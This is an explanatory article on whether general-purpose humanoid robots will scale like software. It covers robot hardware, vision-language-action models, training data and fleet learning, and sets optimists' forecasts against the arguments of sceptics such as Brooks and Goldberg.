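# Humanoid robots: will general-purpose physical labour scale like software?

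## What humanoid robots are and what it would mean for labour to scale like software

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and is built to work in places made for people. For most of their history, humanoids were research projects. Several companies now make them for practical work and describe them as general-purpose, meaning that they can take on many different tasks, including some that nobody specifically prepared them for. A conventional factory robot, by contrast, repeats a programmed movement at a fixed station, and engineers have to reprogram it when the job changes.

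Much of the excitement about humanoids comes from an analogy with software. Once a company has written a program, it can run it on a million computers for little more than the price of the electricity. The neural networks behind chatbots have also kept improving as developers fed them more data and computing power. If physical work scaled the same way, the supply of labour could grow faster than it has in any economy so far. Whether it can depends largely on the robot's components and how it acquires its skills.

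### The parts of the machine

Atlas, made by the American firm Boston Dynamics, is a fairly typical large industrial humanoid. The company's *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists a height of 1.9 metres, a weight of 90 kilograms and 56 degrees of freedom. A degree of freedom is one independent way of moving. A human elbow has one because it bends in only one direction, while a shoulder has three. Actuators move the robot's joints. An actuator is a package of motor, gearing and electronics that turns stored energy into motion. Older versions of Atlas used hydraulics. The company switched to electric actuators in 2024 because, according to its *Atlas evolution from research robot to industrial humanoid*, they are simpler, quieter and waste less energy.

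Hands are harder to describe accurately. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that makers report three different quantities as "degrees of freedom": joints, joints that a motor drives, and motors. The small gap in McKinsey's *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?*, which credits the human hand with up to 27 degrees of freedom and an advanced robot hand with 21, may therefore be misleading. One research hand, the Pisa/IIT SoftHand, moves nineteen joints with a single motor. Its fingers close together around an object, but it was not designed to turn the object over in its palm. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) therefore counts only independently controlled inputs unless it states otherwise, and this is the sensible number to ask a vendor for.

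Humanoids carry several kinds of sensor. *Fauna Sprout* (2026) lists those on Sprout, a robot about as tall as a small child: a stereo camera that measures depth, four short-range distance sensors, four microphones and a motion sensor that tracks how the body tilts and accelerates. Touch sensors are rarer and newer. Figure's Figure 03 robot has fingertip sensors that register a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. It also has a camera in each palm for when the hand blocks the view from the head.

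An onboard computer coordinates these parts. In Sprout, it is an NVIDIA module that sends commands to small microcontrollers, which run the motors. A battery of modest capacity supplies the power. Figure 03 carries a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery in its torso, which lasts five hours according to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*. That is an average of about 460 watts, less than a toaster uses. Atlas runs for four hours, or two with heavy lifting, then walks to a station and changes its own battery in three minutes.

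### Why builders copy the human body

Stairs, door handles, shelves and hand tools are designed for a body of roughly human size and reach, so a company that buys a robot with that body need not rebuild its workplace. Boston Dynamics sells Atlas on this basis, saying it can use the same workstations and equipment as the staff. NASA's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* (2026) gives an example of the work makers hope humanoids will do. A self-driving tugger train can pull boxes through a warehouse all day, but someone still has to load and unload it. A humanoid could do the loading and then move on to another job.

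Another argument for the humanoid shape is that it helps with training. People are the best available source of examples of useful movement, and a robot with human-like arms, legs and fingers can copy them more directly than a machine with a different shape, such as a forklift.

None of this makes legs necessary. McKinsey advises executives to ask whether a robot can switch between tasks in human surroundings, and to care less about whether it looks human. A legged robot has to work to stay upright, unlike a wheeled one on a flat warehouse floor. Some of the strongest results on learned skill come from non-humanoid robots with two arms and simple two-jawed grippers, bolted to a table or mounted on a mobile base. Progress towards general-purpose robots therefore does not automatically favour humanoid ones.

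### From a camera image to a moving joint

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to pack a mug, a book and a phone charger into a box. The program in charge is nowadays likely to be a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one such model from the company Physical Intelligence in enough detail to follow the job through. (Their tests included folding a box together; the packing is an invented example.)

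A higher-level model first turns the order into a next step, such as "pick up the mug". The lower-level model receives that step, the current joint positions and images from up to four cameras (one at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear). It also gets up to six earlier frames from each camera, spaced one second apart. Because "pick up the mug" doesn't specify where to grip the mug, a separate image-generating model can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, with the mug in the gripper.

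All of this goes into a network of about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Four billion of them belong to a vision-language model that had already learned what a mug is from images and text. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", uses that model's results to produce an *action chunk*, a set of commands for the next 50 time steps, or one second of movement at 50 steps a second. The robot carries out only 15 or 25 of those steps (0.3 or 0.5 seconds) before it switches to a newer chunk computed from fresh images.

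Robots work in chunks because large models are slow. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains that one pass through the network produces many control steps, so the arm can move smoothly even though the model couldn't run fast enough to compute each step separately. The robot continues with the old chunk while the computer works out the next, which *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes as overlapping inference with execution. As a result, the robot always acts on slightly old information. If the mug slips, the gripper may keep closing on air for a few tenths of a second. A three-minute packing job takes between 360 and 600 chunks, and the robot can knock the mug over during any of them.

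How does a network produce a chunk at all? The obvious way would be to predict the average of what people did in similar situations, and it fails. If half the demonstrators took the mug by the handle and half by the rim, the average hand goes somewhere in between and misses both. π0.7 and many of its rivals use a method called flow matching instead. During training, the software takes a recorded chunk and blurs it with random noise:

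blurred chunk = τ × recorded chunk + (1 − τ) × noise

Here τ is a number between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the clean recording). The network sees the blurred chunk, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recording. When the robot is at work there is no recording, so the computer starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in five steps:

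new chunk = old chunk + 0.2 × predicted direction

Each run ends at either the handle or the rim, depending on the noise. A simple controller then drives every joint towards its target, pushing harder the further away the joint is and less hard the faster the joint is moving.

Unlike a table-mounted robot, a humanoid must keep its balance while it reaches into a box, and a correction that arrives half a second late is no use for that. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three models that run at different speeds. A slow model interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one sets targets for all the joints 200 times a second, and a small network of ten million parameters handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Using this system, a Figure robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without help in a four-minute run of 61 actions. This was the company's own demonstration, and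 one good run is little evidence of how often the robot would fail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* takes a related approach, with one model for multi-step planning and another for motor control, plus a lighter motor-control model that runs on the robot itself.

### Where the skill comes from

Nobody programs these movements by hand, and the reason is known as Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, yet lacked "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because our ancestors had a very long time to evolve these skills, while abstract reasoning is recent. Speakers at a conference covered in Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) pointed out the same pattern in today's humanoids, which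 can do backflips while many still struggle with stairs or a glass of water. The evidence for the paradox as a general law is weaker than its fame suggests. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and that people don't talk about the many tasks that are easy, or hard, for both humans and machines. Recognising objects was also a stock example until deep learning made it routine after 2012. More usefully, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) treats the paradox as a shortage of data. People fill the web with explanations of calculus, but no one posts, or could write, instructions for how to move your wrist while scrubbing a greasy pan.

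So companies have to make the data. The oldest method is imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded human demonstrations. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, given the images and the instruction that went with them. The usual way to record demonstrations is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance while a computer logs every command. The main advantage of these recordings is that they fit the robot's body exactly. But each hour of recording ties up a robot and an operator for an hour. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) calls the method "slow, costly, and hardware-bound" and adds that it tends to yield the same few tasks in the same few rooms.

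People collect handheld gripper data without a robot, by carrying instrumented grippers with cameras into homes, shops and workplaces and doing ordinary tasks with them. Xiaomi gathered over 100,000 hours this way, compared with about 7,200 hours from its own robots, and another AI model captioned the whole collection in about two weeks. The recordings show where the gripper went but not how a particular robot arm should move it there. Video from head-mounted cameras is even further from robot data, since it shows hands at work but contains no robot commands. π0.7 was still trained partly on such video.

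Developers combine these sources in two stages. Pretraining is broad training on a large mixed dataset, and post-training is a shorter round for a particular robot or task. Pretraining makes post-training more effective. The engineer Benjie Holson drew up a "Robot Olympics" of household chores, such as using a key, spreading peanut butter and turning a sock inside out, which he thought would force robotics beyond its current methods. Physical Intelligence gave a pretrained model under nine hours of extra data for most tasks, and it succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A model trained on images and text but without robot pretraining succeeded at none of the tasks. A 52% success rate is far too low for paid work, but Holson had expected some of these tasks to need a sense of touch, which the robots lacked. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple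 grippers could do.

Imitation limits a model's performance because the model learns its teachers' pace and mistakes along with the skill. Reinforcement learning instead uses trial and error, with a reward for success. On real robots this takes machine time, and someone has to define success and reset the objects after each attempt. But it can improve a skill the robot has already partly learned. Physical Intelligence reports better success rates and more completed tasks per hour, and needed only a few hours of data for precise work. Recordings of the practice runs can also be used to train other models. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on them, including the failures, with labels for speed, mistakes, and quality on a scale of one to five. When the robot is working, the model is always prompted for quality five and no mistakes. It matched specialist models that reinforcement learning had tuned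 for one job each, and was faster at laundry and box folding. Versions trained without the labels or without the recorded runs did worse on every task in that comparison.

Simulation lets a robot's control network learn by trial and error quickly and without damaging hardware. Figure trained its balance network entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments at once and over 1,000 hours of human movement as the model to imitate. Even if each environment ran no faster than real life, an hour of this would give almost 23 years of practice. Because a simulator only approximates the world, developers vary the simulated conditions at random so that the network does not come to depend on any one version of them. This worked for balance, but that does not show that a simulator can stand in for a crumpled shirt or a wet sponge, where success depends on how soft things give way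 under the fingers.

### Learning, copying and supply

"Scaling like software" bundles together three claims. The learning claim is that more data and computing bring predictable gains in skill. The copying claim is that a skill learned once can go to every robot at almost no cost. According to the supply claim, capacity can be added quickly and cheaply. A rough identity shows how they fit together, with a human-equivalent hour as the amount of robot work that matches one hour of work by a person:

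human-equivalent hours = number of robots × hours each one works × output per hour compared with a person's

A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year at half a person's pace, would supply 20 million human-equivalent hours, about as much as 10,000 full-time employees. Better learning could raise the pace, and copying could bring the improvement to all 10,000 machines overnight, but neither would add more robots. The distinction between improving machines and adding them matters a lot for robots, because each of the three claims can be true while the others are false. It hardly matters for ordinary software, since the computers mostly exist already and can switch from one program to another.

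*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a model that improved with more data but needed further training before its skills transferred to robots. Its errors in predicting movements fell as Xiaomi's researchers added recordings from handheld grippers, and fell by a smaller amount as they enlarged the model. Transferring what it had learned to robots, and getting it to respond to ordinary instructions, took about 10,000 further hours of recordings, most of them made on robots. The training did not increase the number of robots at work. This copying problem comes from differences in embodiment, the particular body a model controls, so it does not arise between identical robots. It may also be shrinking. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold a T-shirt on a larger, heavier pair of arms for which they had no laundry data, and it did as well as expert operators did on their first try with those arms. Google DeepMind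 (2026) reports that adapting its on-device model to a new body takes a few hours of data.

When Boston Dynamics launched its production Atlas, it promised that once one robot learns a task, every other Atlas can have it immediately. In the same announcement, Boston Dynamics (2026) said that all deployments for 2026 were already committed and that it planned to add new ones in early 2027. A factory can't use a copied skill until its robot arrives. Copying also doesn't require learning, since a routine that an engineer wrote by hand transfers between identical machines just as well.

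Tesla's Optimus has the opposite problem. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that output rose roughly tenfold within months, to several hundred robots a week in August 2026, but that the robots still could not handle generalised tasks. Most of them stay inside the company for testing, training and data collection, and those in its factories do specific programmed jobs in supervised areas. Tenfold growth is also easier from a few dozen robots a week than from a few thousand, and *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, the article in The Information on which Lambert drew, describes a company still struggling to build the robots reliably. Still, several hundred new robots a week can record a great deal of data, and if the learning claim is right, that data is how unskilled robots would become skilled.

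## The case that general-purpose robots will arrive soon and spread like software

The boldest forecasts for robots rest on all three claims, with learning, copying and supply each speeding up the others. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, expects humanoid robots to outnumber people. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced "the ChatGPT moment for robotics" in January 2026, according to TechFinitive's *Nvidia declares “ChatGPT moment” for robotics at CES* (2026). The founders of Generalist AI and Physical Intelligence talk more about robots' skill than about how many robots there will be. Both companies build robot foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on varied data and then adapted to many robots and tasks. The consultancy Bain expects that within five years robots will probably do a wide range of physical tasks at a cost that rivals or beats human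 labour.

None of them sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together from what they have said, it goes roughly like this:

1. A lack of intelligence, more than poor hardware, has held robots back (learning).
2. Large neural networks can supply that intelligence (learning).
3. Robot skill is now growing with data and computing power, as the skill of language models did between GPT-2 and GPT-3 (learning).
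4. Once one robot has a skill, every other robot can have it (copying).
5. Each robot at work sends back data that improves the rest (learning and copying, but only once there are robots at work).
6. Robots become cheap when factories make them in large numbers, and cheaper still when robots help to build them (supply).
7. AI that automates research will speed up robotics too (mainly learning).

Few of these people would agree with everything on the list. Musk, for example, thinks hardware is a large part of the problem, and the two start-ups say little about factories.

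### Intelligence as the bottleneck

Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, has the best argument that robots are limited by intelligence rather than hardware. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Training General Robots for Any Task*, he recalls robots from more than a decade ago that could clean an entire house when a person teleoperated them. The motors and grippers were the same with or without the person, so the robots must have lacked the intelligence to do it on their own. Hausman thinks simple grippers would have been good enough for chopping vegetables, too. Better hands let a robot do more in principle, but software can't yet use simple hands as well as a human operator can.

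This is strong evidence about the machine's skill, but whether it could have replaced a cleaner also depends on its speed, its price and how often it breaks down.

Some hardware makers agree with Hausman. 刘 (2026) reports in *具身智能规模化前夜，NVIDIA在修一条所有人都要走的路* that Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, blamed factories' slow uptake of robots on low efficiency and poor generalisation. Wang sells robot bodies, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, and low efficiency can have mechanical causes. Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that humanoids pose three hard problems: real-world intelligence, the hand, and manufacturing at scale. He considers the hand harder than all the other electromechanical parts combined, and says Tesla had to design its own actuators because nobody sold suitable ones.

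Hausman argues for large models by describing how earlier approaches fell short. Engineers first tried to write rules for every situation, but there were too many situations. Then they split the problem into perception, planning and control, and trained a separate program for each. That worked better, but errors in one program caused failures in the next, for instance when the planner relied on a wrong estimate of where a glass stood. Training a single network to go straight from camera images to movements avoided this problem, but it took enormous amounts of data. The robots also still lacked common sense, because they could learn only from their own experience. Developers now get that common sense from a vision-language model, like the one inside π0.7.

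Generalist rejects that last step. It trained about 99% of its GEN-1 model's parameters from scratch, and Generalist (2026) calls training on images and text a "crutch" for developers who don't have enough physical data. The company collects its data from people who wear low-cost devices during ordinary activities. By April 2026 it had over half a million hours, and it used no robot data in pretraining. Physical Intelligence trains mostly on robot data it collected itself. Musk plans an "Optimus Academy" in which 10,000 to 30,000 of Tesla's robots would practise different tasks, alongside millions of simulated ones.

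The software analogy fits better if recordings of people are enough to train robots, because their skills can then improve without factories having to build more of them. If robots have to gather the experience themselves, the pace of learning depends, at least at first, on how quickly people build and run them. Those who expect general-purpose robots soon also disagree about what form the robots should take. Musk and Bain are betting on humanoids, while Physical Intelligence wants a model that lets any robot do any task.

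### The GPT-3 comparison

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could attempt many tasks but did few of them well enough to sell. Its successor, GPT-3, was built in largely the same way at a much larger scale, and companies could use it for jobs such as writing advertisements. The robotics company Generalist thinks robotics has just taken the same step. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that errors fell predictably as the company added data. Five months later, its next model, GEN-1, reached 99% success on several simple tasks. Generalist expects each new generation to master harder tasks.

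GPT-3 became famous because it could pick up a task from an example in its prompt, with no further training. A user could show it one question with its answer, then ask another. The closest parallel in robotics came in August 2026, when Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that picks up physical tasks in the same way. GEN-1.5 keeps the last 30 seconds of video, sensor readings and actions in memory. Engineers insert a 3- to 12-second recording of a person using handheld grippers to do something like unscrew a jar. The robot then tries the task immediately.

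Across ten tasks, 59% of attempts succeeded. The success rate rose to 83% when Generalist gave the model ten small training updates, using five minutes of recordings per task. Those updates changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model already had most of the skill. The recording can also come from a simulator, although the model had never trained on simulated data.

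In another test, Generalist briefly trained the model to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot was given a banana instead of the brush, it swept with that. When it was given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company could not find this use of a dustpan in its training data.

Generalist says it never trained GEN-1.5 to learn from examples in this way. That makes the result the best evidence for the comparison with GPT-3, because a general ability appeared without anyone building it in. The scores are harder to compare. Generalist gives GPT-3's average as roughly 45% with one example and up to 65% with about a hundred, but those figures come from a broad set of language tests, while GEN-1.5's come from ten short tasks that Generalist chose. The company also describes skills learned from a single recording as more brittle than trained ones.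 Longer jobs leave more room for mistakes. A robot with an 83% chance of completing each step would finish a ten-step job about 16% of the time, unless it could recover from its errors, as GEN-1.5 sometimes does.

The optimists disagree about how far along this path robotics is. Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, promotes GEN-1.5 as the "GPT-3 moment for robotics". GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, so at the same pace the ChatGPT moment for robots would come around the start of 2029. Huang had announced the ChatGPT moment seven months before GEN-1.5 came out, although Fortune (2026) noted that in the keynote itself he said it was "nearly here", and that a year earlier he had called it "around the corner". In November 2026 Nvidia's own vice-president for robotics, Deepu Talla, was more cautious. He told reporters in Seoul that robot brains were not yet good enough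 for very precise work with five fingers, and that general-purpose humanoids needed considerable further research, according to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"[인터뷰]*. His remarks suggest that intelligence is still the bottleneck.

### Robots that learn from each other

Peter Diamandis, who interviewed Musk in January 2026, used surgery to explain why copying matters. Patients want to know how often a surgeon has done the operation. A robot surgeon, he argued, could draw on every operation that any robot like it had ever performed. (Musk's claim that Tesla's robots will outdo the best surgeons within a few years needs much more than this.)

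In fleet learning, the robots also produce the training data. Hausman thinks robots doing paid work will eventually be the largest source. He calls the cost of such data "basically negative", since the work pays for the recording. Better data improves the models, so the robots can do more jobs and collect more data.

The hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would record 40 million hours of data annually. It would pass the half-million hours that Generalist had in April 2026 in less than five days. But many of those hours would repeat the same few jobs, and Generalist found with GEN-0 that the quality and variety of data mattered more than the amount.

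Physical Intelligence has tried a small version of the loop with π\*0.6, a predecessor of π0.7. The robot attempts a job, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes step in to correct it. Part of the model learns from these marks to predict, at any point in the job, whether the attempt is likely to succeed. The company then uses these predictions in training to choose which actions the robot should repeat more often and which it should avoid. On three jobs (assembling boxes, making espresso and folding laundry), this more than doubled the work the robot did per hour.

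Real work also turned up problems that a simulator would probably have missed. One shipment of flat cardboard boxes had bad perforations, so the robot kept picking up two at once. It learned to separate them and push the spare one away. At the espresso machine, the robot pressed down the coffee so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. 30 to 50 corrected attempts were enough to make it gentler.

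However, the gentler touch did not make the robot better at folding boxes. Tobi Springenberg, Hausman's colleague, calls the method a "repeatable recipe" and hopes that skills will carry over between similar tasks as the company scales up. Until they do, a fleet gets better at the jobs it already has, but each new job needs its own round of practice. Hausman says the company turned to reinforcement learning because performance levelled off when it simply collected more demonstrations of the same kind.

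The loop is also hard to start, because hardly anyone wants a robot that can't do anything useful yet. Tesla's cars could record data from the beginning because people were driving them anyway. When Patel raised this problem, Musk accepted it as "an important limitation", and the Optimus Academy is his answer. Physical Intelligence is more hopeful about getting past this stage. It had expected to need about five years before a robot could do something valuable for a customer, but Hausman says it got there much sooner.

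### Cheap robots and robots that build robots

Musk's case for rapid growth is the most mathematical. In the January interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that a humanoid's usefulness is the product of three things that each grow exponentially:

usefulness = AI software × AI chips × dexterity

If each of the three factors doubled every two years, usefulness would grow eightfold in that time, or double every eight months. But multiplying the factors implies that faster chips can make up for poor dexterity, and a robot that can't hold a needle doesn't sew any better with twice the computing power. In many jobs the weakest factor sets the limit, so the slowest growth rate matters most.

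Musk adds a fourth effect, "Optimus building Optimus", which he says is not happening yet. If robots did a share *s* of the work in a robot factory, and each robot still took the same total amount of work to build, then:

output per human worker = 1 / (1 − *s*) times the old output

Patel asked Musk how much of the human work in one of Tesla's large factories the third version of Optimus could do. Musk wasn't sure, but guessed 10 to 20%, "maybe more". At 20%, each human worker would turn out 1.25 times as many robots as before. At 90%, it would be ten times as many. Human labour stops limiting production only as the robots' share of the work gets close to 100%. So the runaway growth depends on robots that can already do nearly everything in a factory, including the jobs that are hardest to automate.

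Musk told the investor Ron Baron that labour and materials should cost $20,000 to $30,000 per robot about a year after production reaches a million robots a year, according to another transcript from The Singju Post. He also expects Optimus production to rise more slowly at first than that of most new products, because few of its parts have an existing supply chain. Bain bases its case more on demand, pointing to a possible shortage of nearly 8 million manufacturing workers by 2030 and to robots that can work around the clock. Even so, it expects deployments to grow only steadily until 2030, and rapidly after that.

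### AI that speeds up robotics research

All of this could go faster if AI did more of the research. Musk said in March 2026 that AI had begun to improve itself and might be fully automated as early as 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2026). Faraday, an AI agent from the start-up Inherent, is more concrete evidence, because it can reproduce published scientific findings without seeing them first.

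Much of robotics research is ordinary software work. To build GEN-1, Generalist spent months stabilising the training and writing specialised code to make the model run fast enough. AI agents could shorten this work considerably. But they can't make a robot fold a hundred real shirts in a minute, so physical tests would take up a growing share of the time. In *Ep 161* of the investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast, Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, says he noticed as a graduate student that the robots in any laboratory stood still for most of the day. An AI that planned experiments day and night could keep them running.

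### Who profits from the forecast

Almost everyone who makes this case would gain from others believing it. Musk wants Optimus to make up 80% of Tesla's value, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia sells the chips and simulators that robot developers use, and already earns about $10 billion a year from robots, cars and drones, out of total revenue of roughly $303 billion (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Generalist was valued at $2 billion in June 2026, in a funding round led by Radical Ventures that included Nvidia's venture arm, according to Sacra's *Generalist*. Some of the proponents who seem to confirm one another's claims therefore have money in the same company.

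Physical Intelligence also has a model to sell, but it has published more of its methods and released some models for others to test. Bain earns its fees from the kind of executives who read its brief. It advises most of them to experiment with prototypes but not to commit significant capital yet.

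## The case that general-purpose robots are many years away

The best-known sceptics also have robots to sell. Rodney Brooks began building humanoids at MIT in 1992, co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later sold thousands of upper-body humanoids to factories. His current firm, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he recalls investors asking why he bothered with these, since everyone knew that humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels. Both men would gain if buyers stopped waiting for humanoids, but they also know what it takes to keep robots running in customers' buildings.

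A careful sceptic accepts that robots are improving and that general-purpose ones will exist one day, but thinks many separate problems must all be solved first. Recordings of skilled handwork are scarce, and the robots that could gather more of them aren't yet useful enough for many people to buy. A skilled robot would still have to be safe near people, run for a whole shift and cost less than the worker it replaces. Meanwhile, simpler machines will take many of the jobs that might have funded its development. Brooks therefore calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match human workers at a lower price within decades.

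### Why touch matters

Brooks's main evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she attempts the same task with her fingertips anaesthetised. She can still see the matches and feel the forces in the rest of her hand, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

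When Brooks wrote his essay, Figure and Tesla were both planning to teach their robots from videos of people doing chores, but video doesn't record what those people's fingertips felt. Teleoperation is only slightly better, because the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches.

Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all took off, despite similar objections, once developers stopped hand-crafting rules and let networks learn from data. Brooks argues that in each case engineers had first put the raw signal into a suitable form. Speech software, for example, typically cuts a recording into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice by frequency before any learning starts. Engineers knew what to keep because telephone companies had already worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has done the equivalent work for touch, which people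 still can't record, send to someone else and play back.

This is the most original part of the essay, but three examples don't establish a general rule. One reader pointed out in the comments that sceptics used to argue that a machine couldn't master language from text alone, because it had never seen or felt the things that words refer to. Brooks concedes that language models succeeded without that experience, and that their success made his head spin. A network might likewise learn to infer from video what the fingers felt.

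Later evidence supports the optimists on this point. Brooks had cited the "Robot Olympics", a set of chores from his Robust.AI colleague Benjie Holson, to show how far robots were from ordinary dexterity. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in about half of their attempts at those chores without any sense of touch. So vision can take robots further than Brooks's essay suggests.

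A robot hand guided by vision alone may still fall well short of a human hand. When a reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job, Brooks replied that she is a law clerk and could not do many factory jobs. His example of a task that needs touch was reaching into a bag without looking, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. Figure has since put touch sensors in its robots' fingertips, so at least one of the companies he criticised no longer relies on vision alone.

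Brooks also thinks that robots are learning the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns a *policy*, a rule that maps its current sensor readings to its next action. People instead seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. The higher-level model in π0.7 partly addresses this by planning the next step, but the robot doesn't use touch to carry it out. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks says he is confident for at least the next ten years that companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong thing. He also suspects, with less confidence, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

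### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025) thinks that learning from data will win in the end, and asks how long it will take. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, a *Science Robotics* editorial, he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The estimate comes from a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, a company that is optimistic about general-purpose robots.

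The size is plausible. Someone who read 250 words a minute without ever sleeping would get through about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years, which is roughly the scale of the text behind a large language model of 2024. The biggest teleoperated robot dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, and many people and robots working in parallel had needed a little less than a year to make it. Hence:

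time to close the gap = 100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data collected per year = 100,000 years

Goldberg doesn't seem to mean this as a forecast, since he also hopes to live to see general-purpose robots. The units also don't match, because a year of reading and a year of robot recordings hold very different amounts of information, and much of a robot's video shows the same table from one second to the next. His November 2025 talk, announced in MIT LIDS's *MIT Robotics Seminar* (2025), described a "100,000x" gap instead. That wording is better because a ratio between two datasets doesn't indicate how quickly the smaller one will grow.

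The supply of robot data could grow very quickly. A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots would record 100,000 years (876 million hours) of data in 22 years, and a million such robots would do it in under three months. The data gap therefore exists mostly because there are too few robots that people want to use.

Optimists also reply that a robot needn't learn everything from robot data. Models such as π0.7 start with much of what can be learned from those 100,000 years of text and images. This was already true of some models when Goldberg wrote, and nobody knows how much robot data they need on top. Optimists can also cite newer evidence that companies have found a cheaper way to record data. Generalist has half a million hours, or about 57 years, of recordings from people wearing small devices. Goldberg wouldn't count these as robot data, because they contain no commands to a robot's motors,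 but some of the most capable models so far were trained on them.

Goldberg's editorial discusses two other ways to get data without robots, simulation and online video. Simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover finger movements from flat images precisely enough. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve that in the foreseeable future.

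So he recommends putting useful robots to work now, using what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers split a job into parts that they can test and replace separately. For example, one program might locate a parcel and another calculate the joint angles needed to reach it. Learned models do the parts that are hard to write as explicit rules. Ambi's sorting machines work this way. They drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person steps in to help. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, which Ambi used to develop a different skill, stacking.

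This is good evidence that a robot can pay for its own data without being general-purpose, but weaker evidence that the method leads to general-purpose robots. At a rate of 22 years of data every four years, the gap would take about 18,000 years to close. Most of the recordings also show parcels, so they are of little use for training a robot to do laundry. Goldberg hopes that companies can move from each skill to a closely related one, but nobody has shown how far they can get this way.

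Hausman of Physical Intelligence wants almost the same approach as Goldberg, in which robots do paid work and the data from that work improves them, but without the hand-engineered parts. His company's work on boxes, espresso and laundry has since shown that a mostly learned system can keep getting better at a real job. But by then, Goldberg's machines had been sorting parcels for paying customers for years.

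Other roboticists are just as divided. At a large conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six of them debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation", according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls the idea that more data is the answer fundamentally flawed. His view carries some extra weight because his company sells a humanoid, Digit. The same summary quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who said in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. It gives π0.7 as a counterexample, because it nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without being trained for that task.

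Goldberg himself was still making the argument in January 2026, in an interview published as *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

### Specialised machines as competitors

Many warehouse robots need neither fingers nor legs. Brooks notes that suction grippers have become much better over the past eight years at picking items out of jumbled piles, and now do this better than any jointed robot hand. Companies have changed the plastic of their shipping bags to suit the suction cups. Goldberg also argues that simple grippers often outperform human-like hands, according to the notes for The Investor's Podcast's *TECH010*.

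McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* finds that the first commercial pilots mostly involve repetitive work in predictable places, such as carrying containers along mapped routes. Wheeled robots and conveyor belts already do this work well, so humanoids have to compete with them. Humanoids would face less competition in messy, changeable work, but they can't do much of it yet.

Figure's chief executive has replied that the world can have millions of types of robot, each with its own task, or one humanoid that does them all. There is a sound economic point behind this:

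cost per machine = design cost ÷ number of machines built + cost of building one

Suppose designing a specialised machine costs $10 million. The design adds $10,000 to the cost of each machine if a thousand customers buy one, but $500,000 if only twenty do. Specialised machines should therefore win the jobs that thousands of workplaces share, while a general-purpose robot could take on the many jobs that are too rare or change too often to justify one. No one has yet shown this with humanoids.

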